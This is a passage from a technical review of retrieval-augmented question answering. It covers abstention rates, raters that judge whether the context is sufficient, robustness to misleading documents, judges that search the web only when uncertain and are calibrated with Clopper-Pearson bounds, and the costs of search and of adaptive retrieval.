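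Models also abstain less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer when the documents contain enough information. The Gemini figure matches the one reported for FreshQA, where 77% of the contexts were sufficient. But models also abstain less when the documents don't help. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites a result from Joren and colleagues in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

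Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, showed that passages that are accurate but too general make models less likely to abstain. For example, a model asked which disease the drug lovastatin treats might read that it treats hyperlipidemia, when the answer is one specific form, familial hyperlipidemia. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters abstained 13.8 percentage points less often after reading such passages than after reading passages about the drug that mentioned neither the specific disease nor its broader family. This figure adjusts for how often the models abstained on the same questions with no passage. About half of the extra answers were wrong. To confirm the cause, the researchers edited passages that named the exact disease, either replacing its name with the family's name or deleting the whole sentence. Models abstained 17.4 points less often after the replacement than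 after the deletion. Using a 14-billion-parameter model did not solve the problem, nor did a confidence threshold or an instruction to abstain when the passage names only a broad category.

### Combining the rating with the model's confidence

Since neither the rating nor the model's confidence is enough alone, Joren and colleagues combined them with logistic regression. Let s be 1 if the rater calls the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, and let p be the model's own estimate that its answer is right. The estimated probability of a wrong answer is

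P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bs + cp)))

The weights a, b and c come from answers already labelled right or wrong, and the system abstains when the estimated probability is too high. Because s has only two values, the rule is equivalent to two confidence thresholds that differ by b/c. If b were −0.8 and c were −4, a system that required a confidence of 0.8 with insufficient context would accept 0.6 with sufficient context. The model can still answer from memory when the documents don't contain enough information, but it has to be more confident.

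The gains over using confidence alone varied by model and task. On HotpotQA, selective accuracy rose by more than 10 points for Gemma 27B at the high-accuracy end of the curve and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on Musique because the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, which reduced the rule to a threshold on confidence alone.

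Gemma answered only 18.4% of the Musique questions correctly in this test. Joren and colleagues suggest that with so many errors, the model's confidence already captured most of what could be predicted. Another likely reason, based on the accuracy table, is that Gemma got only 23% of Musique questions right even with sufficient context. A label showing that the context is sufficient helps little if the model usually fails to put the facts together.

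### What the rater adds to the cost

For the open models, Joren and colleagues computed confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and having the model judge correctness five times. FLAMe can process only short texts, so they split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the context sufficient if any chunk was. They capped contexts at 6,000 tokens, so FLAMe processes at most four chunks, which can run in parallel, and outputs a short verdict for each. Sampling the 20 answers alone requires processing up to 120,000 tokens if the server processes the full context again for each answer. Servers can avoid most of that by reusing the processed context, but the model still has to generate 20 answers.

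Gemma 27B and FLAMe are similar in size, so the outside rater takes far less compute than the model's own confidence estimate. The combined rule needs both, so the rater's compute is added to that of the confidence estimate. For the commercial models, the rater accounts for most of the overhead, because Joren and colleagues asked those models for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, which takes no sampling.

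A rater with 24 billion parameters takes a lot of compute relative to a small answering model. Joren and colleagues therefore tried training Mistral 7B to abstain by replacing a fifth of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know". But on Musique, abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%.

Chen and colleagues built a much smaller rater called RINSE, whose largest part has 1.5 billion parameters. It adds three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's activations resemble those it has when the evidence is sufficient. They measured how often a rater scores a sufficient set of passages above an insufficient set built from the same example. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

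| Rater | Score over six datasets | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 36.5 ms |
| GPT-6 Luna with Joren and colleagues' prompt | 0.784 | One call to OpenAI's model |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, one-word verdict | 0.664 | 31.8 ms |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model with Joren and colleagues' prompt | 0.540 | 5,566 ms |

The comparison with GPT-6 Luna somewhat favours RINSE because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26 to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. On passages from two real search methods, the scores were much closer, at 0.813 and 0.800. The small model's result is clearer. The prompt that worked for Gemini made the small model slow and hardly better than guessing. RINSE's time also varies, and one question in twenty takes more than 603 ms.

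Tests of such raters can be misleadingly easy. One simple method counts how many of the question's words appear in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, this count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. It scored 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions to fit the passage.

RINSE is a filter that runs before the model answers, so it can save the work of writing an answer. Chen and colleagues tested it with 12 open models, giving each 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without. With the filter, the models answered on average 51% of the questions with insufficient passages, down from 64%, and 78% of those with sufficient passages, down from 86%. It saved 13.3% of the time spent writing answers. That is a modest return, though an operator could choose another threshold.

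### Training the rater on the model's success rate

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, account for right answers from insufficient documents by having the rater predict how often the model will answer correctly. They show a model the same question with different pieces of evidence, sample ten answers for each combination, and record how many are right. They then train the model to predict that success rate before it answers. The score is the probability the model assigns to answering rather than seeking more information, which it computes in one pass without generating text.

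Before training, the models mostly responded to the amount of evidence. On Musique questions that need a chain of three facts, one model saw only the paragraphs with the first two facts. It gave a probability of 0.71 to answering, although it succeeded only 6% of the time. After training, the probability fell to 0.16. When the system answered only the highest-scoring half of the cases, training raised accuracy from 65.4% to 74.0% on medical exam questions and from 39.4% to 42.6% on Musique.

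A model's rating of its own chances of success is an internal confidence signal, but the rater can also be a separate model. Li and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the success of Kimi K2.6, and its overall error was no higher than that of Kimi's own trained estimate on any of the three datasets. The main work is in the preparation. The medical exam questions alone required 7,280 sampled answers from each model, and the scores apply only to the model that wrote the answers.

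### Telling the model to abstain

Instructing a model to abstain adds only a sentence or two to the prompt and is sometimes enough. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts. When instructed to answer only from the material and say what was missing, it made none. The same instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 90% to 6%, but the model also withheld answers to 7% of the covered parts. The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations, such as changing "most programmes" to all programmes. The pilot had only 30 cases.

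The 12 open models that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse. They were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered in 40 to 99% of those cases. Some also refused more than a quarter of the questions that the documents did answer. Most of these models were small or old. The tests were also harder, because Chen and colleagues often removed one fact from a relevant set of passages, while Mohammadi's material left out whole topics. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested more than 30 model variants on flawed documents, and the models correctly refused less than half the time when a question came with several documents.

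Models can also refuse questions they could have answered correctly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that this often happened when every retrieved document was irrelevant. Training reduced these refusals, but models that became better at deciding when to refuse did not necessarily become better calibrated.

### When a document is wrong

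A false document can pass a sufficiency check because it contains an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares false documents with missing evidence on the same 1,000 questions, taken from HotpotQA and Natural Questions (a set of real search queries). It tests three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

Each question came with five passages in one of four conditions. In the supportive condition, all five passages contained the answer. In the degraded condition, three did, and the other two were related passages without it. In the missing condition, none did. In the misleading condition, one passage contained a false answer, and the other four contained no answer. To create the false answer for a question about who sang a particular song, Setiawan replaced the singer's name, Tami Lynn, with Anne Archer throughout the passage. A clean replacement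 was possible for 532 of the questions.

On those questions, models explicitly instructed to abstain answered at most 1% of the time when the evidence was missing. When given one false passage, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the passage's false claim and only 3% were correct. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, answering 74.3% of the Natural Questions items when given the false passage.

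The table compares five policies, averaged over the models and question sets. The last two columns show how often each policy withheld an answer to a question that the model had answered correctly when given supportive passages and the simple instruction. The first of these two columns is zero for the simple instruction by definition.

| Policy | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Correct answers withheld, supportive | Correct answers withheld, degraded |
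|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Second pass without documents, answers compared | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Second pass without documents, passages compared | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

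Step-by-step reasoning helped little because the models were still reasoning about whether the passages held an answer. The last two policies add a call in which the model answers from memory. If the model abstains on that call or its confidence is below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the documents. Otherwise, one policy abstains unless the two answers share most of their words. The other has a small outside model check the answer from memory against each passage, and abstains if any passage contradicts it.

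The call without documents takes little compute because the prompt is short, but the policies withhold many correct answers. On Natural Questions, comparing answers cut Llama's answer rate in the misleading condition from 74.3% to 10.4%, but with supportive passages it withheld 63% of the answers that Llama would have got right. Systems retrieve documents largely because the model can't answer correctly without them, and these models were right from memory on only 12% of the 532 questions. When the answer from memory is confident but wrong, the check rejects a correct answer based on the document. If the model has no answer from memory, the check has no effect. Phi-4-mini abstained without documents on 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and its answer rate in the misleading condition barely moved, from 13.6% to 13.0%. The check also fails if the model's answer from memory matches the passage's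 wrong answer.

To find out how much of the loss came from the model misremembering answers, Setiawan replaced the remembered answer with the correct one for Llama on Natural Questions and compared it with the passages. With supportive passages, the share of correct answers withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate with misleading passages changed little, from 7.4% to 6.9%. With degraded passages, the system still withheld 58.3% of correct answers, perhaps because the outside model treats related passages that lack the answer as contradictions. Real systems don't have the correct answer, but the result suggests that a better source than the model's memory, such as a separate search, could remove much of the loss when the documents are good.

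## Searching the web only when the first judgement is uncertain

A web search can supply facts missing from both the model's memory and a poor set of documents, but each search adds a fee and a delay. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests a system that searches only when a judge model's uncertainty is too high. The judge is a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. It first decides from memory, and the system accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge decides again with the results in its prompt. If its uncertainty is still too high, the system abstains and leaves the answer to a person.

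In one example, a model was asked who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants, and it answered Steve Carell. Judging from memory, Qwen3-14B accepted the answer and called it a well-documented fact. The first search result named Johnny Depp, and the judge rejected the answer once the search results were in its prompt. However, the system searches only when the first verdict is highly uncertain, so a confident wrong verdict goes through without a search.

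### Two thresholds on one score

The uncertainty score is predictive entropy. The judge writes "True" or "False" and then a short explanation. If p is the probability of "True" at that point and 1 − p the probability of "False", the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. It is also 0.33 when p is 0.1, because the judge then gives a probability of 0.9 that the answer is false. An entropy below 0.33 therefore means that one of the two verdicts has a probability above 0.9. Like other scores based on token probabilities, entropy can be computed without an extra model call.

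The system searches the web using the question as written and copies the title, snippet and web address of each of the top three results into the judge's prompt, without opening the pages. The prompt also includes an instruction to go by the results if they support or contradict the answer, and to use best judgement if they are inconclusive.

The first threshold applies to the entropy of the verdict from memory, and the second to the entropy of the verdict after a search. To set them, Badshah and colleagues run both stages on every answer in a labelled set, so they can work out which verdicts any pair of thresholds would have accepted. For each pair, they count the accepted verdicts and how many of those are wrong. They discard every pair whose error rate could plausibly exceed the limit, then choose the remaining pair that accepts the most verdicts.

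### Bounding the error rate

Suppose a pair accepts 100 verdicts in the labelled set and 13 of them are wrong. The true error rate could be higher than 13%, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the highest true rate at which 13 or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, this would happen 4.7% of the time, so the bound is slightly lower, at 19.9%. At the same 20% rate, 14 or fewer errors would occur 8.0% of the time, so the bound for a pair with 14 errors is higher, at 21%. A 20% limit therefore allows the pair with 13 errors but not the one with 14.

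The margin shrinks as the sample grows. A pair that accepts 1,000 verdicts can pass with 178 errors. The bound is of little use with very small samples. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives an example with 4 defects in a sample of 20 items. The observed rate is 20%, but the upper limit from the same calculation is 40%.

### What the guarantee covers

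If the pair of thresholds is fixed in advance, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate among accepted verdicts is no higher than the bound. The 95% reflects chance in which questions are drawn for the labelled set, so up to one set in twenty may give a bound that is too low. The error rate is an average over questions like the labelled ones, and the judge can do much worse on a particular topic. If the questions, the answering model or the judge changes, the calibration has to be redone.

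The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Badshah and colleagues labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by having a 7-billion-parameter model compare it with reference answers. When they instead used exact string matching, which marks a right answer as wrong if its wording differs, coverage for one judge on NQ-Open at a 15% limit fell from 56% to 0%.

The way they choose the pair leaves a larger gap. With 1,000 labelled answers, the calibration can compare up to a million pairs, and some pairs whose true error rate is above the limit will pass by luck. If 100 such pairs each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99% of the time. The real risk is much smaller because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts, but the 95% no longer strictly applies to the chosen pair.

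Badshah and colleagues close the gap with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs compared. With a million pairs, each one has to pass at a level of one in 20 million. At a 20% limit, a pair that accepts 1,000 verdicts can then include only about 135 errors, down from 178. With Qwen-8B both answering and judging, the correction cut coverage at that limit from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, and by 7 points or less on the two easier question sets. Their main results use the uncorrected thresholds, so the coverage figures in those results don't come with the full guarantee.

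Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a less wasteful correction that tests settings in an order chosen beforehand, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Pairs of thresholds have no obvious order, but developers can learn one from separate data. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, choose their thresholds on one part of the labelled data and certify them on another. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid when developers choose both thresholds by searching a grid of pairs.

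Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, accept a weaker guarantee to gain coverage. Their rule requires at least one error fewer than the limit allows, so with a 20% limit, a pair can pass with up to 19 errors in 100 instead of 13. But the rule controls the chance of error only on average over possible labelled sets, and any single calibration may well exceed the limit.

Badshah and colleagues tested the uncorrected thresholds by splitting each question set in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average error rate was at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. At a 20% limit it was often about 18%, which is roughly what the bound's margin would produce. The 95% figure applies to individual calibrations, though, and an average doesn't show how often individual splits went over the limit.

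### How much the search adds

The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA, NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), TriviaQA, and PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame. Qwen-8B and Llama-70B wrote the answers, and four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judged them. The table shows coverage, the percentage of answers on which the system accepted a verdict, at a 20% error limit, first without search and then with it.

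| Answers from | Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | Qwen-4B | 47 → 91 | 1 → 14 | 4 → 100 | 0 → 14 |
| Qwen-8B | Qwen-8B | 59 → 100 | 7 → 82 | 3 → 100 | 5 → 74 |
| Qwen-8B | Qwen-14B | 87 → 100 | 14 → 81 | 15 → 100 | 35 → 86 |
| Qwen-8B | Llama-8B | 77 → 100 | 22 → 83 | 21 → 100 | 40 → 85 |
| Llama-70B | Qwen-4B | 67 → 98 | 7 → 32 | 5 → 35 | 9 → 34 |
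| Llama-70B | Qwen-8B | 82 → 99 | 22 → 47 | 8 → 48 | 27 → 47 |
| Llama-70B | Qwen-14B | 84 → 100 | 12 → 51 | 15 → 77 | 24 → 53 |
| Llama-70B | Llama-8B | 48 → 86 | 2 → 32 | 12 → 77 | 2 → 27 |

Coverage rose in every row, often by a lot. Much of the gain came from more accurate verdicts rather than better selection of which verdicts to accept. On Qwen-8B's PopQA answers, the Qwen-8B judge was right 44% of the time from memory and 88% of the time with search results. When 88% of verdicts are right, only 12% are wrong, so a system with a 20% error limit can accept them all.

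A limit of 20% is also loose. With a 10% limit, coverage of Qwen-8B's NQ-Open answers ranged from 2% to 20%, depending on the judge, and with a 5% limit it was zero for all four judges.

A control experiment casts some doubt on how much the evidence itself contributes. Badshah and colleagues ran the second stage with the search prompt but left the space for results empty, using Qwen-8B as both answering model and judge. At a 20% limit, coverage on HotpotQA was 5% from memory alone, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results. On TriviaQA the figures were 59%, 83% and 100%. So more than half of the gain on each dataset appeared without any evidence. They write that controls without search reached at most 7% on HotpotQA, but this is true only of the other two controls.

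One possible explanation is that judges working from memory accept too many wrong answers, and an empty list of results makes them more likely to reject. Asking the judge only whether its first verdict was correct had almost no effect, with 7% coverage on HotpotQA. A developer could therefore try a prompt with an empty list before paying for a search, since it requires one more model call but no search fee.

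Searching sometimes makes the judge less certain. When Qwen-8B both answered and judged, entropy rose after the search for 14% of PopQA answers, 20% of TriviaQA answers, 28% of NQ-Open answers and 29% of HotpotQA answers. This can be good if the first verdict was wrong. It can also mean that the snippets conflict or cover only part of the question, in which case the system may abstain at the second threshold. Fetching more results didn't help. When Qwen-8B judged Llama-70B's PopQA answers, coverage fell from 48% with three results to 36% with nine.

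A better uncertainty score sometimes helped more than extra evidence would have. Badshah and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to predict whether its own verdict was correct. At a 10% limit on HotpotQA, this raised coverage from 4% to 44% with the same search results. This fine-tuning requires access to the judge's weights and some of the labelled data.

### When the search results change

The guarantee assumes that a search returns the same quality of evidence after calibration as before. Badshah and colleagues tested this by repeating the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later, again with Qwen-8B in both roles. They compared the old and new top three results by dividing the number of shared pages by the number of distinct pages across both lists. This overlap averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. Two lists that share two of their three pages have an overlap of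 0.5, so the results changed noticeably but far from completely.

They kept the old thresholds and applied them to verdicts based on the new results. At a 20% limit, the error rate on HotpotQA stayed at 18% and coverage went from 74% to 72%. On TriviaQA, the error rate went from 16% to 15% and coverage stayed at 100%. The error rate also stayed below the target at the other limits.

This is reassuring for questions with settled answers, which make up most of both sets. It is weaker evidence about questions on news or prices, where the right answer can change within three months, or about a search provider that suddenly changes its ranking. An operator who expects such changes can periodically label a fresh sample and recalibrate, or use a method that adjusts its thresholds as new verdicts arrive.

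### What the search costs

Badshah and colleagues report how often the system searches, but not how long it takes or how much it costs. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025), gives some figures for the same search service with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A verdict from memory took 1.65 seconds on average, and a verdict based on one search took 3.15 seconds, including just under a second for the search itself. The service charged $1 per 1,000 searches.

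With Qwen-14B judging TriviaQA answers at a 20% limit, the two-stage system accepts about 45% of verdicts without a search. At the GPT-4o-mini timings, it would take an average of 1.65 + 0.55 × 3.15 = 3.4 seconds per answer, slightly longer than searching every time without a first verdict. To save time, the system would have to skip the search for more than 52% of answers, but with Qwen-4B as the judge it skipped only 9%.

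Searching only when the first judgement is uncertain can save money. If each judgement reads 400 tokens and writes 60, it costs about $0.0001 at GPT-4o-mini's list price, a tenth of the search fee. Always searching then costs $1.10 per 1,000 answers, and the two-stage system costs about $0.70. At Qwen-4B's search rate the saving disappears, because the extra first judgements cost as much as the avoided searches.

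A more thorough search costs much more. The full procedure in *SAGE* runs three searches and ten model calls, rewriting its query after each round. It took 26 seconds and cost about $0.0043 per answer. Agreement between the judge and human graders was measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of ambiguous questions, it was 0.38 without search, 0.65 after one search and 0.91 with the full procedure. That is a large gain for less than half a cent, but a user would notice the delay. These answers were short, and a long answer contains many claims that may each need their own search.

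Calibration adds a one-off cost, mostly for labelling, since the web searches for 1,000 labelled answers cost only a dollar. A smaller labelled set reduces coverage. With Qwen-8B in both roles on HotpotQA, 200 labelled answers gave 55% coverage at a 20% limit, compared with 74% for 1,000.

### Putting a price on each search

The 45% figure is surprisingly low, since Qwen-14B could give verdicts on 87% of the same TriviaQA answers from memory within the same error limit. The calibration maximizes coverage regardless of how many searches that takes. The two-stage system runs about 55 searches per 100 answers to gain 13 verdicts over memory alone, or about four searches per extra verdict. When Qwen-8B judges its own NQ-Open answers, the system gains 75 verdicts per 100 answers with at most 100 searches, or at most about 1.3 searches per extra verdict.

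Some of the TriviaQA searches are probably unnecessary even for full coverage. With search, Qwen-14B's error rate was 14%, well below the limit of 20%, so the system had room to accept more verdicts from memory. The published algorithm tries pairs of thresholds, starting with the strictest threshold for the first judgement. It replaces a pair only when another accepts more verdicts, so a tie goes to the pair that searches more. Breaking ties the other way would reduce searching without lowering coverage on the labelled set, although the error rate would move closer to the limit.

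We can use Chow's costs to work out how the thresholds would change if each search had a cost. As before, a wrong verdict costs 5 and an abstention costs 1. Suppose a search costs S, and the errors and abstentions that remain after it cost an average of 0.4 per answer. If the first verdict has probability p of being right, the average cost is 5(1 − p) for accepting it, S + 0.4 for searching and 1 for abstaining. The system should choose the option with the lowest average cost.

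| Price of a search, S | Accept the first verdict if p is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | search |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | search |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | search |
| more than 0.6 | 0.80 | abstain |

As searches become more expensive, the first threshold loosens until searching stops. The second threshold stays at 0.80 because it applies only after the system has paid for the search. If the operator sets an error limit instead of these costs, the two thresholds affect each other. Accepting more verdicts from memory uses up more of the permitted errors, so the second threshold may have to become stricter.

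The table assumes that a search is equally useful for every uncertain answer. In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) makes and tests a similar assumption when deciding which photo-search queries to pass from a small model to a larger one. The larger model scored 0.928 on the queries passed to it and 0.932 on all queries, so the assumption nearly held. Kotte chose the cheapest threshold that met an accuracy target, which reduced cost by 31% compared with always using the larger model. The assumption is less safe for web searches, since a question that the judge finds hard may also be one that three snippets can't settle. A system that could predict this would abstain on some questions without searching.

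If the system sends the answers it abstains on to a person, the price of a search hardly matters, because four searches and the judgements that follow them cost less than half a cent, far less than a minute of that person's time. A stricter search budget makes more sense when users are waiting, or when the system drops the questions it abstains on. An operator can take the price of searches into account and still keep the statistical guarantee. Under the corrections that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the guarantee holds for every passing setting simultaneously, so the operator can use the same labelled data to pick the one with the fewest searches.

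### Wrong verdicts and wrong answers

The error limit applies to the judge's verdicts, so it covers false accepts and false rejects together. A system that shows users only the answers judged correct exposes them only to the false accepts, so the limit doesn't directly limit the errors they see.

The counts below are invented. Each system has accepted verdicts on 100 answers, and in both of them 20 verdicts are wrong.

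| | Judged correct, is right | Judged correct, is wrong | Judged incorrect, is right | Judged incorrect, is wrong | Wrong verdicts | Wrong among answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak answering model | 15 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 20% | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Strong answering model | 70 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20% | 5 of 75, or 7% |

Most of the first system's correct verdicts are rejections of wrong answers, which users never see, and half of the answers users do see are wrong. The second system meets the same limit, and most of the answers it releases are right, but it withholds 15 of its 85 right answers.

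The limit on verdict errors does imply a loose ceiling on the error rate among released answers, which can't exceed the verdict error rate divided by the share of answers the judge calls correct. For the first system, that ceiling is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. To guarantee at most 10% errors among released answers with the same share called correct, the operator would need a verdict limit of 3%. In these experiments, coverage with entropy as the uncertainty score never exceeded 21% even at a limit of 5%, although the fine-tuned score reached 71% coverage on PopQA.

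A better solution is to calibrate on the released answers directly. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues) does this for a simpler system with one threshold on the answering model's own uncertainty. It applies the same Clopper-Pearson bound, but counts wrong answers among those released. A two-stage judge could do the same by counting only the answers it calls correct. The first system would then have 30 usable cases per 100 verdicts instead of 100, so it would need more labelled answers for an equally tight bound.

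Other published error limits use another denominator. Sun and colleagues divide the wrong answers a system accepts by all the questions it receives. In their example, a stage accepts 10 of 100 answers and 2 of those are wrong, so the error rate is 20% of accepted answers but 2% of all questions. A system can lower the second rate just by abstaining more often, even if the answers it still gives are no more reliable.

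## Deciding during a search when there is enough evidence to answer

Many questions need more than one search, because the first search supplies a name that the second has to look up. After each round, the system can answer, search again or give up.

A system can stop searching early to save further rounds, and abstain to avoid errors. As before, suppose an error carries a penalty of 5 and an abstention a penalty of 1, so the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.8. If that chance is 0.85, and another round with a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 0.95, the expected penalty from errors falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The system should search again, even though it could already answer. If the chance is 0.5 and more searching wouldn't change it, the system should stop and abstain.

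### Uncertainty scores against elaborate controllers

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve documents, all with Llama 3.1 8B and a search of Wikipedia. Twenty-seven of them use uncertainty scores, such as the average entropy of the answer's tokens. With these, the model first answers from memory, then a small trained classifier uses the score to decide whether to retrieve documents once and answer again.

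The other eight are published controllers, most of which can search several times. IRCoT searches after each sentence of reasoning until the reasoning contains an answer. AdaptiveRAG uses a classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. DRAGIN searches when the model's prediction of an important word is uncertain.

The study counts calls to the language model and to the search system for each question. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, followed by the average number of each type of call.

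| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 (1.0, 0) | 17.6 (1.0, 0) | 63.6 (1.0, 0) | 31.8 (1.0, 0) | 28.6 (1.0, 0) | 10.6 (1.0, 0) |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6 (1.0, 1.0) | 31.2 (1.0, 1.0) | 61.0 (1.0, 1.0) | 37.4 (1.0, 1.0) | 41.0 (1.0, 1.0) | 10.0 (1.0, 1.0) |
| Best uncertainty score | 51.2 (1.8, 0.8) | 31.8 (2.0, 1.0) | 66.2 (1.3, 0.3) | 38.4 (2.0, 1.0) | 41.4 (2.0, 1.0) | 10.4 (2.0, 1.0) |
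| IRCoT | 47.8 (2.7, 2.7) | 26.8 (2.7, 2.7) | 60.8 (2.7, 2.7) | 45.4 (4.4, 4.4) | 43.8 (3.5, 3.5) | 13.8 (4.1, 4.1) |
| AdaptiveRAG | 49.6 (2.0, 1.0) | 28.6 (2.0, 1.0) | 62.8 (1.5, 0.5) | 45.4 (5.2, 2.6) | 41.4 (4.6, 2.3) | 14.0 (3.6, 3.6) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 (4.5, 2.2) | 29.8 (4.3, 2.1) | 66.6 (4.1, 2.1) | 45.6 (5.8, 2.9) | 43.0 (5.1, 2.6) | 13.4 (6.3, 3.2) |
| Perfect decision to retrieve | 60.8 (1.6, 0.6) | 36.0 (1.8, 0.8) | 73.6 (1.4, 0.4) | 50.0 (1.7, 0.7) | 46.0 (1.7, 0.7) | 16.4 (1.9, 0.9) |

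On the first three sets, where most questions need only one fact, the best uncertainty score beat or nearly matched every controller. On TriviaQA, it came within half a point of DRAGIN with less than a third of the model calls. The controllers did better on the other three sets, which require combining facts, and led by 7 points on 2Wiki. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the results on these three sets comparable, which is accurate for HotpotQA but understates the gap on 2Wiki.

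The savings are also smaller than they look. On four of the six sets, the system with the best score retrieved documents for at least 95% of questions, so it was almost the same as always retrieving, but with two model calls instead of one. Some of the scores also require comparing several sampled answers. The published call counts seem to omit those samples, since the counts equal one call plus the number of retrievals.

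A test on 1,659 real user questions from the company MTS AI shows a similar pattern. Always searching gave an average usefulness of 0.736 out of 1. Using a score based on weighted token entropy to decide when to search avoided 9% of the searches and lowered usefulness to 0.728. Perfect decisions would have avoided 52% and raised usefulness slightly, to 0.743. The study did not test abstention.

Simple scores have also worked for deciding when to stop a search that runs in several rounds. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) ranks passages once and shows the model one more in each round, up to five. The system stops when the model repeats its previous answer and the calibrated probability that the answer is right exceeds 0.25. Across three models and two question sets, this kept 94.8% of the F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of running all five rounds, with 62.6% of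 the model calls. With a 550-billion-parameter model and keyword search, it matched running all five rounds on three question sets with 44 to 51% fewer calls. The threshold can be as low as 0.25 because it only controls stopping. An operator who required a probability of 0.8 before showing an answer would have to withhold many of the answers the system stops on.

### HALT: matching evidence to each step

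*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases the stopping decision on the retrieved evidence instead of the model's confidence. The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that breaks a question into follow-up questions and runs a search for each, with a limit of eight rounds. The model rarely stopped on its own and used its whole search budget on 78 to 88% of questions.

HALT starts with a list of claims, one for each fact the answer depends on. For a question about the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, the claims could be that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati. After each round, a verifier compares every claim with each newly retrieved sentence and labels the pair a match, a partial match or no match. The verifier is another 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 9,626 examples from HotpotQA. HALT keeps the best label for each claim and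 stops the search once every claim has a match.

This differs from a sufficiency rater, which makes one judgment about all the evidence together. Roh and Han also tried a single judgment, by asking the original 3-billion-parameter model whether the evidence was enough. On HotpotQA, this method often stopped the search too early, and its F1 score was 1.9 points lower than HALT's.

The two variants of HALT get their claims from different sources. The gold variant takes them from the benchmark's annotations, which mark the sentences that support the correct answer. A deployed system has no such annotations, so this variant only shows what HALT could do with very good claims. The generated variant could be deployed, because a model writes the claims from the question alone, taking about 0.4 seconds before the search starts.

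The generated claims were often poor. The people and things named in them matched the annotated ones with an F1 of 0.46 on HotpotQA and 0.70 on 2Wiki. But when none of the names matched, HALT never stopped the search early. Poor claims therefore mostly waste time and seldom cut a search short.

The table compares HALT with the full search. Exact match is the percentage of answers with the same wording as the reference answer, apart from details such as punctuation.

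| Questions | Claims | Exact match, full search | Exact match, HALT | Rounds, full search | Rounds, HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | Gold | 18.4 | 19.9 | 5.52 | 3.46 |
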